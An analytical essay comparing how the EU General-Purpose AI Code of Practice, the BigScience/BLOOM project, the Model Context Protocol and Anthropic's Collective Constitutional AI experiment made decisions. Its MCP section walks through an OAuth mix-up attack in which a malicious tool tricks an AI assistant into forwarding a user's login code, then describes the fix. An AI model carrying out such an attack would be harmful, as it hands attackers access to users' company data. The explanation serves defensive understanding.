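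Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a lobbying success. The identical wording suggests that the two companies shared a text, but it doesn't explain why the chairs agreed with them. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the chairs reasoned that the maker of a general-purpose model cannot know all the ways others will use it, so the companies that build products on the model should answer for applications that infringe people's rights. The Act also gave the chairs some support, because it defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small, old models discriminate too.

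The EU later postponed the high-risk rules for hiring, which weakens this reasoning in a way the chairs could not have foreseen in March 2025. If a company builds a CV-screening tool on a large model and it rates women's applications slightly lower, neither the tool's maker nor the model's maker has a specific duty under the Act to test for this bias until December 2027. The tool's maker would also struggle to find the cause because it hasn't seen the training data, and the same bias may reach hundreds of other products built on the model.

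In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) settled on two tasks for companies. A company must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other risks that might be systemic, taking account of incidents, similar models and information from the AI Office, then analyse them and decide which are systemic. Discrimination can be reintroduced at this stage, but the company is the first to judge whether it is a systemic risk.

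Automated AI research was also removed from the list of risks that companies must always assess. That change probably matters less, because the chairs had already listed such research in the second draft as a capability that companies should examine when analysing other risks.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, objected to the choice of systemic risks in the first and third drafts. It wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of predicting the state of the technology years ahead. The disagreement over the list was therefore not simply between industry and campaigners.

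### When outsiders have to test a model

The first draft would have required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model. The chairs did not yet know what this should mean. In the same draft, they asked when such testing would be unnecessary and who would count as a suitable tester in such a young industry.

Some participants wanted stricter rules, and others thought outside testing should be entirely voluntary. Model makers feared that they would in effect need permission to release a model. The chairs replied in a box beneath the revised clause. They added a decision tree showing when a company needed an outside assessment, and in specific circumstances let companies explain why they could not arrange one. Results would go to the AI Office only when the model came onto the market, and a company could disagree with its assessors' recommendations.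 The chairs also promised that the AI Office would keep a list of recognised assessors, who would not have to live in the EU.

The third draft made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed this but found the safeguards as a whole "considerably diluted" since the first draft. Industry associations still called the assessments burdensome, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

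The final text makes outside evaluation the rule for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A company may skip it if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The first exception should rarely apply to a model that can do things no earlier model could. The second depends on how many good evaluators exist and how hard the company looked. The comments led to a clearer clause than the one in the first draft, but not to the voluntary rule that some people had asked for.

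The chairs did better on another clause. The first draft required companies to send the AI Office the same safety report they used for their own release decisions. Some respondents objected that lawyers would then insist on approving staff research into risks before it began. The chairs were persuaded and removed the requirement, asking instead for the reasoning behind the decision. The danger is real, because researchers who need a lawyer's permission will probably look for fewer problems. But the AI Office may now receive a more carefully worded document than the one executives read before the release.

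### Complaints about access and burden

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true by headcount. A little over 30 companies were on the reported list for the model makers' workshops, 15 of them American, while about 350 other organisations took part only in the general meetings.

Those organisations had much less chance to speak, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. They submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They couldn't unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. The European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants and didn't receive one, so its secretary general wrote down names from the screen to look for allies. Campaign groups had long asked for their own workshop, but the chairs held one only after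 the third draft. One participant recalled the chairs saying that only minor changes were still possible at that point.

The Commission justified the separate workshops by saying that the Code is mainly addressed to model makers. This is reasonable, since they know best whether a test is feasible. It had also promised all participants minutes of the workshops, but people involved told Corporate Europe Observatory that these never arrived. If so, that is a more serious fault than the workshops themselves, because campaigners can't answer a company's claim that a test is impractical if they don't know about the claim.

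A second complaint concerned the consultants the Commission hired to support the process. One of them, Wavestone, was a Microsoft partner, and another, the think tank CEPS, had the largest technology companies among its paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, although they might be politically problematic. The consultants did not write the Code, but people who dealt with them said they reviewed or summarised written comments. Because there were hundreds of submissions and three weeks to read them, whoever wrote the summaries could influence which objections the drafters noticed.

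After 30 March, most participants could no longer comment. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was meeting leading American companies separately and giving them exclusive access to the latest text. This is the most damaging allegation about the process, because nobody else could object to changes made in those weeks.

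Companies mostly complained about burden. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation, and Google and Microsoft also argued that it went beyond the Act. The US mission to the EU sent a critical letter. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commissioner, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The chairs responded by simplifying the text. For example, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) omits the second draft's numerical indicators for measuring compliance, such as the share of relevant tests that a company repeated every six months. Some of these indicators measured little except paperwork, but outsiders can more easily check whether a company repeated a test than whether it kept a promise to take appropriate measures.

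Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that model makers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the Code. He also said that members of parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final text.

### Who signed, and what followed

Some 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, according to Euronews (2025). Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. The major Chinese companies Alibaba,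 Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The list of signatories has since become shorter. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. At least one small firm, Accexible, was on the list in April but not in September. It is unclear whether the missing companies withdrew or dropped off for another reason. All the large laboratories that signed in 2025 were still on the list.

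The Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the Code was adequate. The companies that signed it set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply it consistently, and much of the discussion about what the clauses mean now takes place there.

The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on these models for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, require access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover Meta, which did not sign the Code, as well as the signatories. The chairs wrote into the Code that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

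The chairs of the first draft described the Code as a bridge until harmonised standards arrived. The Code may have to fill that role for some time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and that only such standards, not the Code, give a presumption of conformity.

In September 2026 the Commission was still publishing the July 2025 text of the code. That text goes out of date more slowly than a list of tests would, because signatories promise to keep their own safety frameworks at least up to the state of the art. They must review these frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if there is a serious incident or a model's abilities change materially. The chairs left most of the updating to the companies, so the EU does not need a new drafting round for every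 generation of models. But a year is a long time between reviews at the current pace, so a lot depends on companies noticing when they need an earlier one.

### Consultation without consensus

The Code is not a consensus by the test used so far, because no rule obliged the chairs to answer objections and a participant who thought an answer poor had nobody to appeal to. The chairs often did answer, though. Boxes in the second draft explained what people had objected to and why the text had changed, which is more than the TLS chairs published when they declared rough consensus on standalone ML-KEM. On discrimination, the Code's chairs addressed the objection without accommodating it, as an IETF working group may.

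Appointing chairs to draft the code had clear advantages. Some participants wanted compulsory outside testing and others wanted none, so either camp could have blocked a testing clause under a unanimity rule. Under rough consensus, the argument might have continued well past August 2025. The chairs could choose a compromise in weeks. They could also keep clauses on dangers such as loss of control, even if some participants thought those dangers speculative.

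Although no participant had a formal veto, some had more influence than others. The Code was voluntary, so the companies could threaten not to sign. One campaigner said that without their signatures it would be "a joke". The Code survived Meta's refusal, but it probably would not have survived if Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had all refused too. Representatives of the people whom a biased model might harm had no signature to withhold, so they could only keep commenting or leave, as Reporters Without Borders did. Even impartial drafters would therefore have had a reason to give companies' objections more weight, though the stricter rule on outside testing shows that this pressure had limits.

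A consensus rule would have protected the campaigners better, but it would also have given the companies an equal right to hold up every clause. The chairs worked on the final text for 102 days after the last comments came in, more than a third of the whole process. A smaller change would have been to publish the text in June for two more weeks of comments, with a short reply to each main objection, so that everyone could see the same wording as the large companies. This would have added about 5% to the time the Code took, and the Code could still have appeared before the duties began.

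## BigScience and the Model Context Protocol

The drafters of the Code could write "appropriate" where nobody knew the right answer, but people who build software have to choose specific values, such as the size of a model they are about to train. BigScience, a collaboration of volunteer researchers, trained a large language model in 2022. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a specification for connecting language models to outside tools, and its maintainers keep changing it while other people's products depend on it. Anyone could join either project, but the two made their decisions very differently.

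### A supercomputer with a date attached

In late 2020, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face began talking to two French public bodies about Jean Zay, a government-funded supercomputer that one of them had built and the other ran. Companies were training the largest language models in private, and the people most likely to be harmed by these models had no say in them. The three parties agreed to train a language model in the open, with around 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Work began in January 2021, and the finished model, BLOOM, came out in July 2022. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) is an account of the project by participants, several of whom worked for Hugging Face.

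More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience. Its ten proposed working groups grew to 30, whose chairs spoke with one another every two weeks. Anyone could read the groups' documents, and engineers settled many technical questions in public on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The groups aimed to move on only after addressing every concern raised by people who had relevant expertise or were directly affected by the decision. This is close to the IETF's rough consensus, though an IETF group also has to answer objections from people who are neither affected nor expert.

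The groups settled different questions in different ways:

| Question | What settled it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the network | Experiments on smaller models | A standard design with a few changes |
| Languages | A starting list, then any three fluent volunteers | 46 human and 13 programming languages |
| Training text | Volunteers' suggestions, then a web crawl to make up the volume | 498 datasets, 1.6 terabytes |
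| Values | Discussion, then a questionnaire | An ethical charter |
| Terms of use | Legal and ethics specialists | A licence that forbids some uses |
| Start of training | The supercomputer's schedule | March 2022 |

### What experiments could settle

The architecture group trained small models that differed in one component, then measured how well each did on tasks it had not been trained for. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022) reports, for example, that ALiBi did best of three ways to tell a model where each word stands in a sentence. Anyone who preferred another method could look at the scores. Like the IETF's running code, the experiments ended arguments that might otherwise have gone on for months.

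The comparisons left some room for judgment, however. The group didn't test mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each word, because no widely used code could train them at the necessary scale. It also added a layer that rescales the numbers entering the network. Small models with that layer did worse on new tasks, but it made training steadier, and a trial run with 104 billion parameters had been unstable. Most of the comparisons used models with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of BLOOM's 176 billion, so the designs that did best may not have been the best at full size.

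BLOOM trained for about three and a half months on 384 processors. Within weeks of the start, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that existing large models were trained on far too little text for their size. They recommended about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, and BLOOM's corpus had about two. By then the BigScience volunteers could not shrink the model or collect ten times as much text. They extended training from 341 to 366 billion tokens by repeating some of the text, which hardly changed the ratio. Nobody in the project had DeepMind's evidence when they chose the model's size, so more discussion would not have prevented the mistake.

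### Three volunteers and a language

The data groups started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and broadened two of the choices on the advice of language communities. Swahili, for example, became a family of African languages. After that, any three participants fluent in another language could add it without the agreement of the other 1,200 people, if the three committed to choosing its sources and guiding how the project processed them.

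Adding a language did little harm to anyone else (in Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the external cost was low), so it made sense to leave the decision to the people who would do the work. The rule also prevented a common fault in multilingual datasets, where software labels text as Yoruba or Wolof and nobody who reads the language checks it.

BLOOM's list of languages depended on which participants had time. Its corpus includes Basque and Wolof but has no German, Russian or Japanese. German was missing even though it came second to English among the languages that participants reported in a survey at the end of the project.

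Being on the list also didn't guarantee that a language had much text. English makes up about 30% of the corpus, while some 20 African languages of the Niger-Congo family share 0.4 gigabytes, or roughly one part in 4,000. Speakers of those languages could take part in the decisions about them, but this couldn't make up for the shortage of online text.

### How far the charter reached

The ethical charter emphasised inclusivity, openness and responsibility. Members found it hard to write because people feel strongly about how values are defined, and few took part until there was a first draft to criticise. The group adopted the latest version through a questionnaire, which reached collaborators who had no time for ethical debates but left them less room to discuss individual points.

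The charter had the most influence on the data. Volunteers found 252 sources, many of them at events they ran with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. They asked some providers, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*, for explicit permission, and fluent speakers set the filters for each language. The charter also guided other choices, and the legal group wrote a licence that lets anyone download BLOOM but forbids uses such as giving medical advice. The charter seems to have had less influence on the choice of architecture, where test scores decided most questions.

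The supercomputer's schedule limited the charter's effect. The natural order was to agree on how to govern other people's text, choose sources, clean the text, then study the result and revise the rules. But the corpus had to be ready when the processors were, so the groups did much of this at the same time. They designed an international organisation to look after the data but couldn't set it up before training began. They also took 38% of BLOOM's corpus from OSCAR, an existing web crawl, to get enough text for their computing time and to stay close to standard practice. Akiki and colleagues criticise other developers for using the web because it is convenient, and call the usual approach "train first, ask questions later". BigScience used the same kind of source, although its volunteers removed the personal details they could detect from that part of the corpus.

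### Who did the work

Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work for 365 people, about 30% of those who registered. This undercounts people who only reviewed documents or argued in meetings, but a minority clearly did most of the building. Most participants were volunteers, and the project was not a legal entity, so it couldn't pay contributors or buy licences for text. Founding an organisation would have taken too long. The informal arrangement let industry researchers join without their managers' formal approval, but it favoured people whose jobs or savings allowed them to work unpaid.

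Only 24 participants answered the survey. They rated communication within the working groups highly and communication between groups much lower. People who joined late struggled to navigate the many channels, and respondents wanted earlier entry, more funding and "a bit more steering". Almost 70% said they would join a follow-up project. With so few answers, the results mostly reflect the views of people who liked the project enough to reply.

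Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that when consensus was too slow to meet a milestone, Hugging Face often assigned its own resources to the problem. Two of its employees also managed the programme, one of them full time. They think it "far from certain" that the project would have succeeded without this help. No rule gave Hugging Face the final word, but whoever finishes a task just before a deadline usually makes the remaining choices, and that person was often a Hugging Face employee. A written rule about who decides in such cases would have let volunteers see when this happened and object.

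### BLOOM among its contemporaries

BLOOM was about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and Meta's OPT, released two months before BLOOM. Le Scao and colleagues describe its performance as competitive, and stronger after further training on a mixture of tasks. Later in 2022, Stanford researchers compared 30 models, mostly on English, and found BLOOM less accurate than OPT. That comparison is fair for English models but harsh on BLOOM, because 70% of its training corpus was not in English. Training BLOOM used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 1,287 for GPT-3, and caused about a twentieth of the emissions, partly because it was trained in France, which gets most of its power from nuclear plants.

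The project's working habits probably outlasted the model. BigScience led to at least 16 papers and several new collaborations, including BigCode, in which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow trained StarCoder, a model that writes code. BigCode let programmers ask to have their code removed from the training data.

Consensus probably didn't delay BLOOM much. Training took three and a half of the project's 18 months, and its start depended on when the processors were free. Because that date was fixed, the time volunteers spent on discussion left some of their other work unfinished. A much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model, as Akiki and colleagues acknowledge, but that team would have had less reason to ask *Le Monde* for permission or to find someone who reads Wolof.

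### From a company's design to written proposals

MCP solves a simpler problem. If five AI assistants each need to reach 20 tools, such as a calendar or a customer database, developers must write 100 connectors. If all the assistants and tools follow one protocol, developers need to write only 25 pieces of software, one for each assistant and tool. Anthropic published the protocol's design in November 2024, and David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, who invented it at the company, led the project.

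The protocol's informal process suited a small team, but outside contributions soon outgrew it. On 31 July 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement of formal governance introduced Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) as the main way for anyone to suggest a change. The Model Context Protocol proposal that set up the governance hierarchy describes it as effectively how people in the project already made decisions.

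The Lead Maintainers, currently Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, head the Model Context Protocol, and each can veto any decision. The governance document calls their role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", an old open-source joke. Six other Core Maintainers steer the specification, and ordinary maintainers look after particular areas. Seats belong to individuals, so maintainers who change employers keep their seats, and no company can claim one. The document lists the maintainers' names but not their employers, which Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to know about the experts in JTC 21, though here anyone can look the people up.

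The joke title comes from the programming language Python, which MCP also took as a model. Python's inventor, Guido van Rossum, held the role until 2018, when he resigned after a bitter argument over a small change to the language. He named no successor, so Python's developers replaced him with an elected council of five. MCP's first governance document likewise made no provision for the departure of its two Lead Maintainers, according to a December 2025 Model Context Protocol proposal that supplied a succession rule. Spahr-Summers has since stepped back.

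### How a proposal passes, and what silence means

A developer at a hospital might want tools to mark results that contain patient data. She has to persuade the working group for that area to sponsor her idea. She then writes the proposal, records the objections people raised, and builds a working prototype, because a design document alone is not enough. A representative of the sponsoring group brings the proposal to the Core Maintainers. If they accept it, she still has to supply the final wording, and if her change alters how programs behave, the project needs an automatic test for it before the proposal becomes final.

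The Model Context Protocol's procedure for the final vote on proposals was changing in late November 2026. One version of its *SEP Guidelines* has the Core Maintainers decide at their fortnightly meeting. Another version, from the same week, requires a recorded vote that stays open for seven days, in which more than half of the Core Maintainers must vote in favour. There are eight eligible voters, including the two Lead Maintainers, so a proposal needs five votes in favour, regardless of absences or abstentions.

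This reverses lazy consensus. On an Apache mailing list, a change goes in if nobody responds. In MCP, a proposal fails if nobody responds, and one that finds no sponsor within 180 days goes dormant and its page closes. Each default suits the kind of decision it governs. An Apache programmer can undo a routine code change, while MCP's design principles say that removing something from the specification is "nearly impossible". Each feature added to MCP also makes work for everyone who implements the protocol, unlike the addition of Basque to BLOOM.

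At the top, MCP decides by majority vote, which named deciders can overrule. Consensus forms lower down, in the working groups, and is one of the things the Core Maintainers consider. They don't have to answer outside objections, though the Lead Maintainers are expected to explain their reasoning in public. The hospital developer can appeal to the Core Maintainers if a working group's leader closes her proposal, but if nobody takes the proposal up, she may never hear why.

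### What the foundation changed

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation. The new foundation's board decides on money, members and new projects, while each project controls its own technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic said that MCP's governance would not change.

One developer correctly wrote in *MCP in 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "can no longer unilaterally change the spec", but most of that change came in July 2025, when people outside the company's original team gained formal votes. The foundation's main contribution is a check on changes to the governance rules. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve an amendment, and then a Linux Foundation company must approve it too. However, only a Lead Maintainer may propose one, so the other six can't remove the veto even if they all agree.

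### A known attack and its fix

The first version of MCP, in 2024, had no standard way for a tool on the Internet to check who was calling it, which was a drawback of releasing it early. In 2025 the maintainers added authorisation based on OAuth, a common standard that lets you give a program limited access to an account without telling it your password.

OAuth is vulnerable to a known attack, called a *mix-up attack*, when one program deals with many login services, as MCP assistants do. Suppose an assistant connects to a malicious tool, whose login service quietly forwards the user's browser to the genuine login page of, say, the user's company. The user logs in, and the company's service returns a one-time code to the assistant. Because the assistant expects the code to come from the malicious service, it sends the code there, and the attacker may be able to exchange it for access to the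 company's data. The fix is for the genuine service to include its name in its reply, so that the assistant can detect the mismatch and stop.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Researchers describe the mix-up attack |
| March 2022 | The IETF publishes the fix as a standard |
| June 2025 | MCP's new version includes OAuth-based authorisation |
| 25 March 2026 | A proposal recommends the fix for MCP |
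| 21 May 2026 | The maintainers lock the text of the next version for testing |
| 28 July 2026 | The new version comes out with the fix |

The proposal took 125 days to become part of the specification. The maintainers locked the text after 57 days, and developers then had 68 days to test it. That is fast compared with the 18 months that standalone ML-KEM needed in the IETF, but the IETF had already done the hard part of the work for this proposal. Users had been exposed for at least nine months before anyone wrote the proposal. That delay came from nobody raising the problem formally, so a faster vote would not have shortened it.

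The Agentic AI Foundation overstates the effect of the change when it says the change closes off this whole class of attacks. The proposal's title only *recommends* that login services name themselves, and the assistant can't check the name if a service omits it.

The rule about old versions took about as long. The complaint behind it came at a meeting of maintainers in New York, where large companies that use MCP called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt". On 1 April 2026 the Core Maintainers agreed that the protocol needed a way to retire features, with "direction agreed, mechanics TBD", according to the Model Context Protocol proposal that followed on 17 April. The July version included the policy, 118 days after that agreement. Outsiders could comment on how features would be retired, but the Core Maintainers had already decided that they would be.

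A bigger redesign took much longer. Under the old protocol, a server had to remember each conversation, so a company with many servers couldn't simply pass each request to whichever one was free. Five contributors raised this problem in a proposal on 8 September 2025, according to mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*. The version that fixed it came out almost eleven months later.

### Slower on purpose

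MCP's first five versions came out about four, three, five and eight months apart. The sixth was due in December 2026, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November moved it to 30 March 2027, another gap of eight months. After that, the maintainers plan a release every six months. At the rate Epoch AI counted, the leading language model changes about five times in eight months.

Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) credits formal governance with letting the maintainers "move faster on critical improvements". The lengthening gaps don't support that, at least for whole releases, though individual proposals can still move quickly, and some have moved too quickly. The maintainers received a proposal for *tasks*, a way to handle long-running jobs, on 20 October 2025 and included it as an experiment in the 25 November version. By April 2026, there was a new proposal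 to move it out of the core and rebuild it as an optional extension. The November version also let tools make fuller use of the assistant's language model through a feature called *sampling*. A proposal to retire sampling arrived less than five months later.

Developers who had built on these features had to redo the work. The November version also had little testing. The maintainers had planned 14 days between locking the text and releasing it, but Soria Parra (2025), in *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release*, delayed the lock by three days and kept the release date, leaving 11 days. The July version had more than two months, and from 2027 the maintainers will stop accepting changes two and a half months before each release. The extra time is worthwhile because mistakes now spread widely. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads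 of the kits developers use to build with MCP.

The project doesn't publish a simple count of open proposals. On 28 November 2026 the Model Context Protocol index listed 46 proposals, 45 final and one accepted. It left out drafts still under discussion, which *MCP in 2026* put at "dozens" in May. The newest proposal is number 3415, but proposals share their numbering with every other change to the code, so the total can't be worked out from it. Ten of the 46 are about the project's own procedures, which is a lot for a two-year-old project.

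According to the roadmap, maintainers have little time for reviewing and spend it first on their own priorities. Proposals outside those areas wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The hospital developer would therefore do better if she worked for a large company and had a colleague in the right working group, even though the rules reserve no seats for companies. BigScience had the opposite problem, with many people able to start work but too few to finish it.

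The longer cycle also delays work on security, one of MCP's priorities. MCP's authorisation relies on a person approving access in a browser, but the caller is increasingly an AI agent working while its user is away. Many tools get around this with keys that users paste in, and anyone who copies such a key can use it. The maintainers want to finish a specification for keys that work only for the program that owns them, and to give agents their own identities. The working group for this was still forming in mid-November.

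## Public input into the rules of a language model

People don't need technical skill to have a view on whether a chatbot should take sides in a political argument, and a few AI companies have asked the public about questions like this. In the most complete attempt, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit in San Francisco, asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the rules that had broad support.

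The experiment's method was called Collective Constitutional AI. In ordinary Constitutional AI, which Anthropic had developed earlier, the company writes a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge the answers of the model in training. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for Claude, the company's chatbot. The experiment kept the training method but replaced their constitution.

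### From 1,127 statements to 275

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had also read news about it. In pilots without this filter, people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

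The participants voted on Polis, an open-source website that people in Taiwan have used to discuss how the government should regulate Uber. Participants on Polis read one short statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own, but they can't reply to anyone else's (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). The organisers started the conversation with 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution, and participants had to vote 30 times before they could add anything.

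Polis chooses the next statement to show a participant partly at random, but it favours statements that people agree with, statements that help to sort people into groups, and new ones. An unpopular statement therefore tends to collect fewer votes than a popular one. A statement with no votes gets 81 times the priority it would have after a great many votes, and a statement with 15 votes gets four times.

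Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person. The Collective Intelligence Project then decided alone which statements to remove, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic. It took out duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

Some of these decisions required judgment. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot in 2023 had no way to report anything. An AI agent with email access can now do so, and a group voting today would have to decide whether it should.

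### How the score works

Polis sorts participants into groups by how they voted. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most cells are empty because nobody sees every statement, so Polis fills them with the statement's average vote. It then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides them into two to five groups. In Anthropic's experiment, it found two groups.

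For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement. The estimate is (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2), so it is one half when nobody has voted yet. The statement's score, called *group-aware consensus*, is the product of these estimates across all the groups. Here is an invented example with 58 voters in one group and 18 in the other:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall agreement | Score |
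|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should admit when it is unsure | 53 of 58 (0.90) | 17 of 18 (0.90) | 92% | 0.81 |
| The AI should put the common good before individual wishes | 57 of 58 (0.97) | 6 of 18 (0.35) | 83% | 0.34 |
| The AI should keep its answers short | 47 of 58 (0.80) | 15 of 18 (0.80) | 82% | 0.64 |

The statement about the common good has slightly more support than the one about short answers, but its score is about half as high because most of the smaller group rejects it. A united group can therefore keep a statement's score low even when everybody else wants it, but one person can't, which makes this rule much easier to work with than unanimity.

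Huang and colleagues had to choose a minimum score for including a statement. Anthropic's constitution had 58 principles containing 95 separate ideas, and they knew that training worked with a constitution of that size, so they went down the ranked list until they also had 95 ideas. This put the threshold at 0.723, about the score a statement gets if 85% of each group agrees with it. They acknowledge that there was no true reference point for the threshold. In the invented example, only the first statement would pass.

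There were too few votes to support such a precise threshold. Even if every vote had gone to a statement that survived moderation, those statements would have averaged only about 139 votes each. If two equal groups each agreed with a statement at a rate of 85%, chance alone could move its score by about 0.1 in either direction. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the threshold, so many statements probably passed or failed by chance.

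The score also depends on how many groups Polis finds. A statement that 90% of every group accepts scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four, so it would pass with two or three groups but fail with four. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, warns in *Group Informed Consensus* that the measure can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

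In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) object to relying on a single division of the participants. Suppose that people with disabilities make up a tenth of each of the two groups, and that all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. Agreement is 90% in both groups, so the statement passes with a score of 0.81. If the people with disabilities had formed their own group, the score would have been close to zero. Polis therefore protects a minority only if it appears as a cluster on the map.

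Blair and colleagues would instead use each statement in turn to divide people into those who agree with it and those who don't, score the other statements across each division, and average the results. Some of those divisions would probably roughly separate disabled people from everyone else, but they might be only a few among hundreds, so a statement's average score might hardly fall. Their method has a clearer advantage when many votes are missing, as Blair and colleagues found in tests on French election surveys and a Polis discussion about Seattle's minimum wage. In Anthropic's experiment, the average participant had voted on only about one in eight of the surviving statements.

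Polis scores a statement by multiplying the groups' agreement rates, while Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in Libya, takes the lowest rate in any group. For example, two statements might each have 60 supporters among 100 people, with 70 people in one group and 30 in the other. If 42 people in the large group and 18 in the small one support the first statement, 60% of each group agrees. If 30 people in each group support the second, everyone in the small group agrees but only 43% of the large group does. Remesh ranks the first statement higher, by 0.60 to 0.43. Polis ranks the second higher, by 0.43 to 0.36, even though most of the large group doesn't support it.

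### Turning votes into a model

The researchers then merged statements that expressed the same idea and rewrote them in the form the training method needs. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Two people separated the ideas and three merged them, and they settled disagreements by consensus. They were the only people in the process who had to agree with each other. The participants didn't vote on the rewritten principles.

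Merging similar ideas affected how much each one counted. If twenty people had independently asked for honesty, it would still appear about as often as an idea from one person. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, uses the word "harmless" six times. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the experiment, Anthropic says it isn't sure it made the right tradeoff.

About half the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and balanced information, and it included a call for answers that suit people with disabilities. Its principles focused more on what the model should do than on what it should avoid.

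For the training, a grader model chose, from each pair of possible answers, the one that better fitted a principle. The model being trained was then rewarded based on these choices. Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution, with the same data and settings, so that any difference between them would come from the principles. It also compared both with Claude Instant 1.2, which it was selling at the time.

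| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 | 0 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 | 0 |

General ability was the same. The two ratings are Elo scores, calculated from people's choices between two models' answers. A 22-point lead means a model wins about 53% of comparisons, so the difference in harmlessness is small, and Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant. Its direction is also a little uncertain, because they label the row "harmfulness" in the table and "harmlessness" in the text.

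The clearest difference was in social bias. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased than the other model in all nine BBQ categories, and less biased than Claude Instant in six. Huang and colleagues think the principle about disabilities may explain the larger improvement in the disability category. They didn't test whether either model followed its constitution, so this explanation is a guess.

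The public model also answered some questions that the model trained on Anthropic's principles refused to answer. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained why scientists think it was real. On surveys of political opinion, however, the public model refused more often. Its answers were also two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because the public had asked it to be impartial.

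### Seven stages, eight months

The process had seven stages: recruiting, voting, moderating, scoring, rewriting, training and testing. The public took part in one of them.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project didn't publish dates for the separate stages. The Collective Intelligence Project began its work on public assemblies in February 2023 and Anthropic published the results that October, so the exercise took at most about eight months. GPT-4 took the lead in Epoch AI's index in March 2023 and still held it when the results came out. The leading model now changes much more often.

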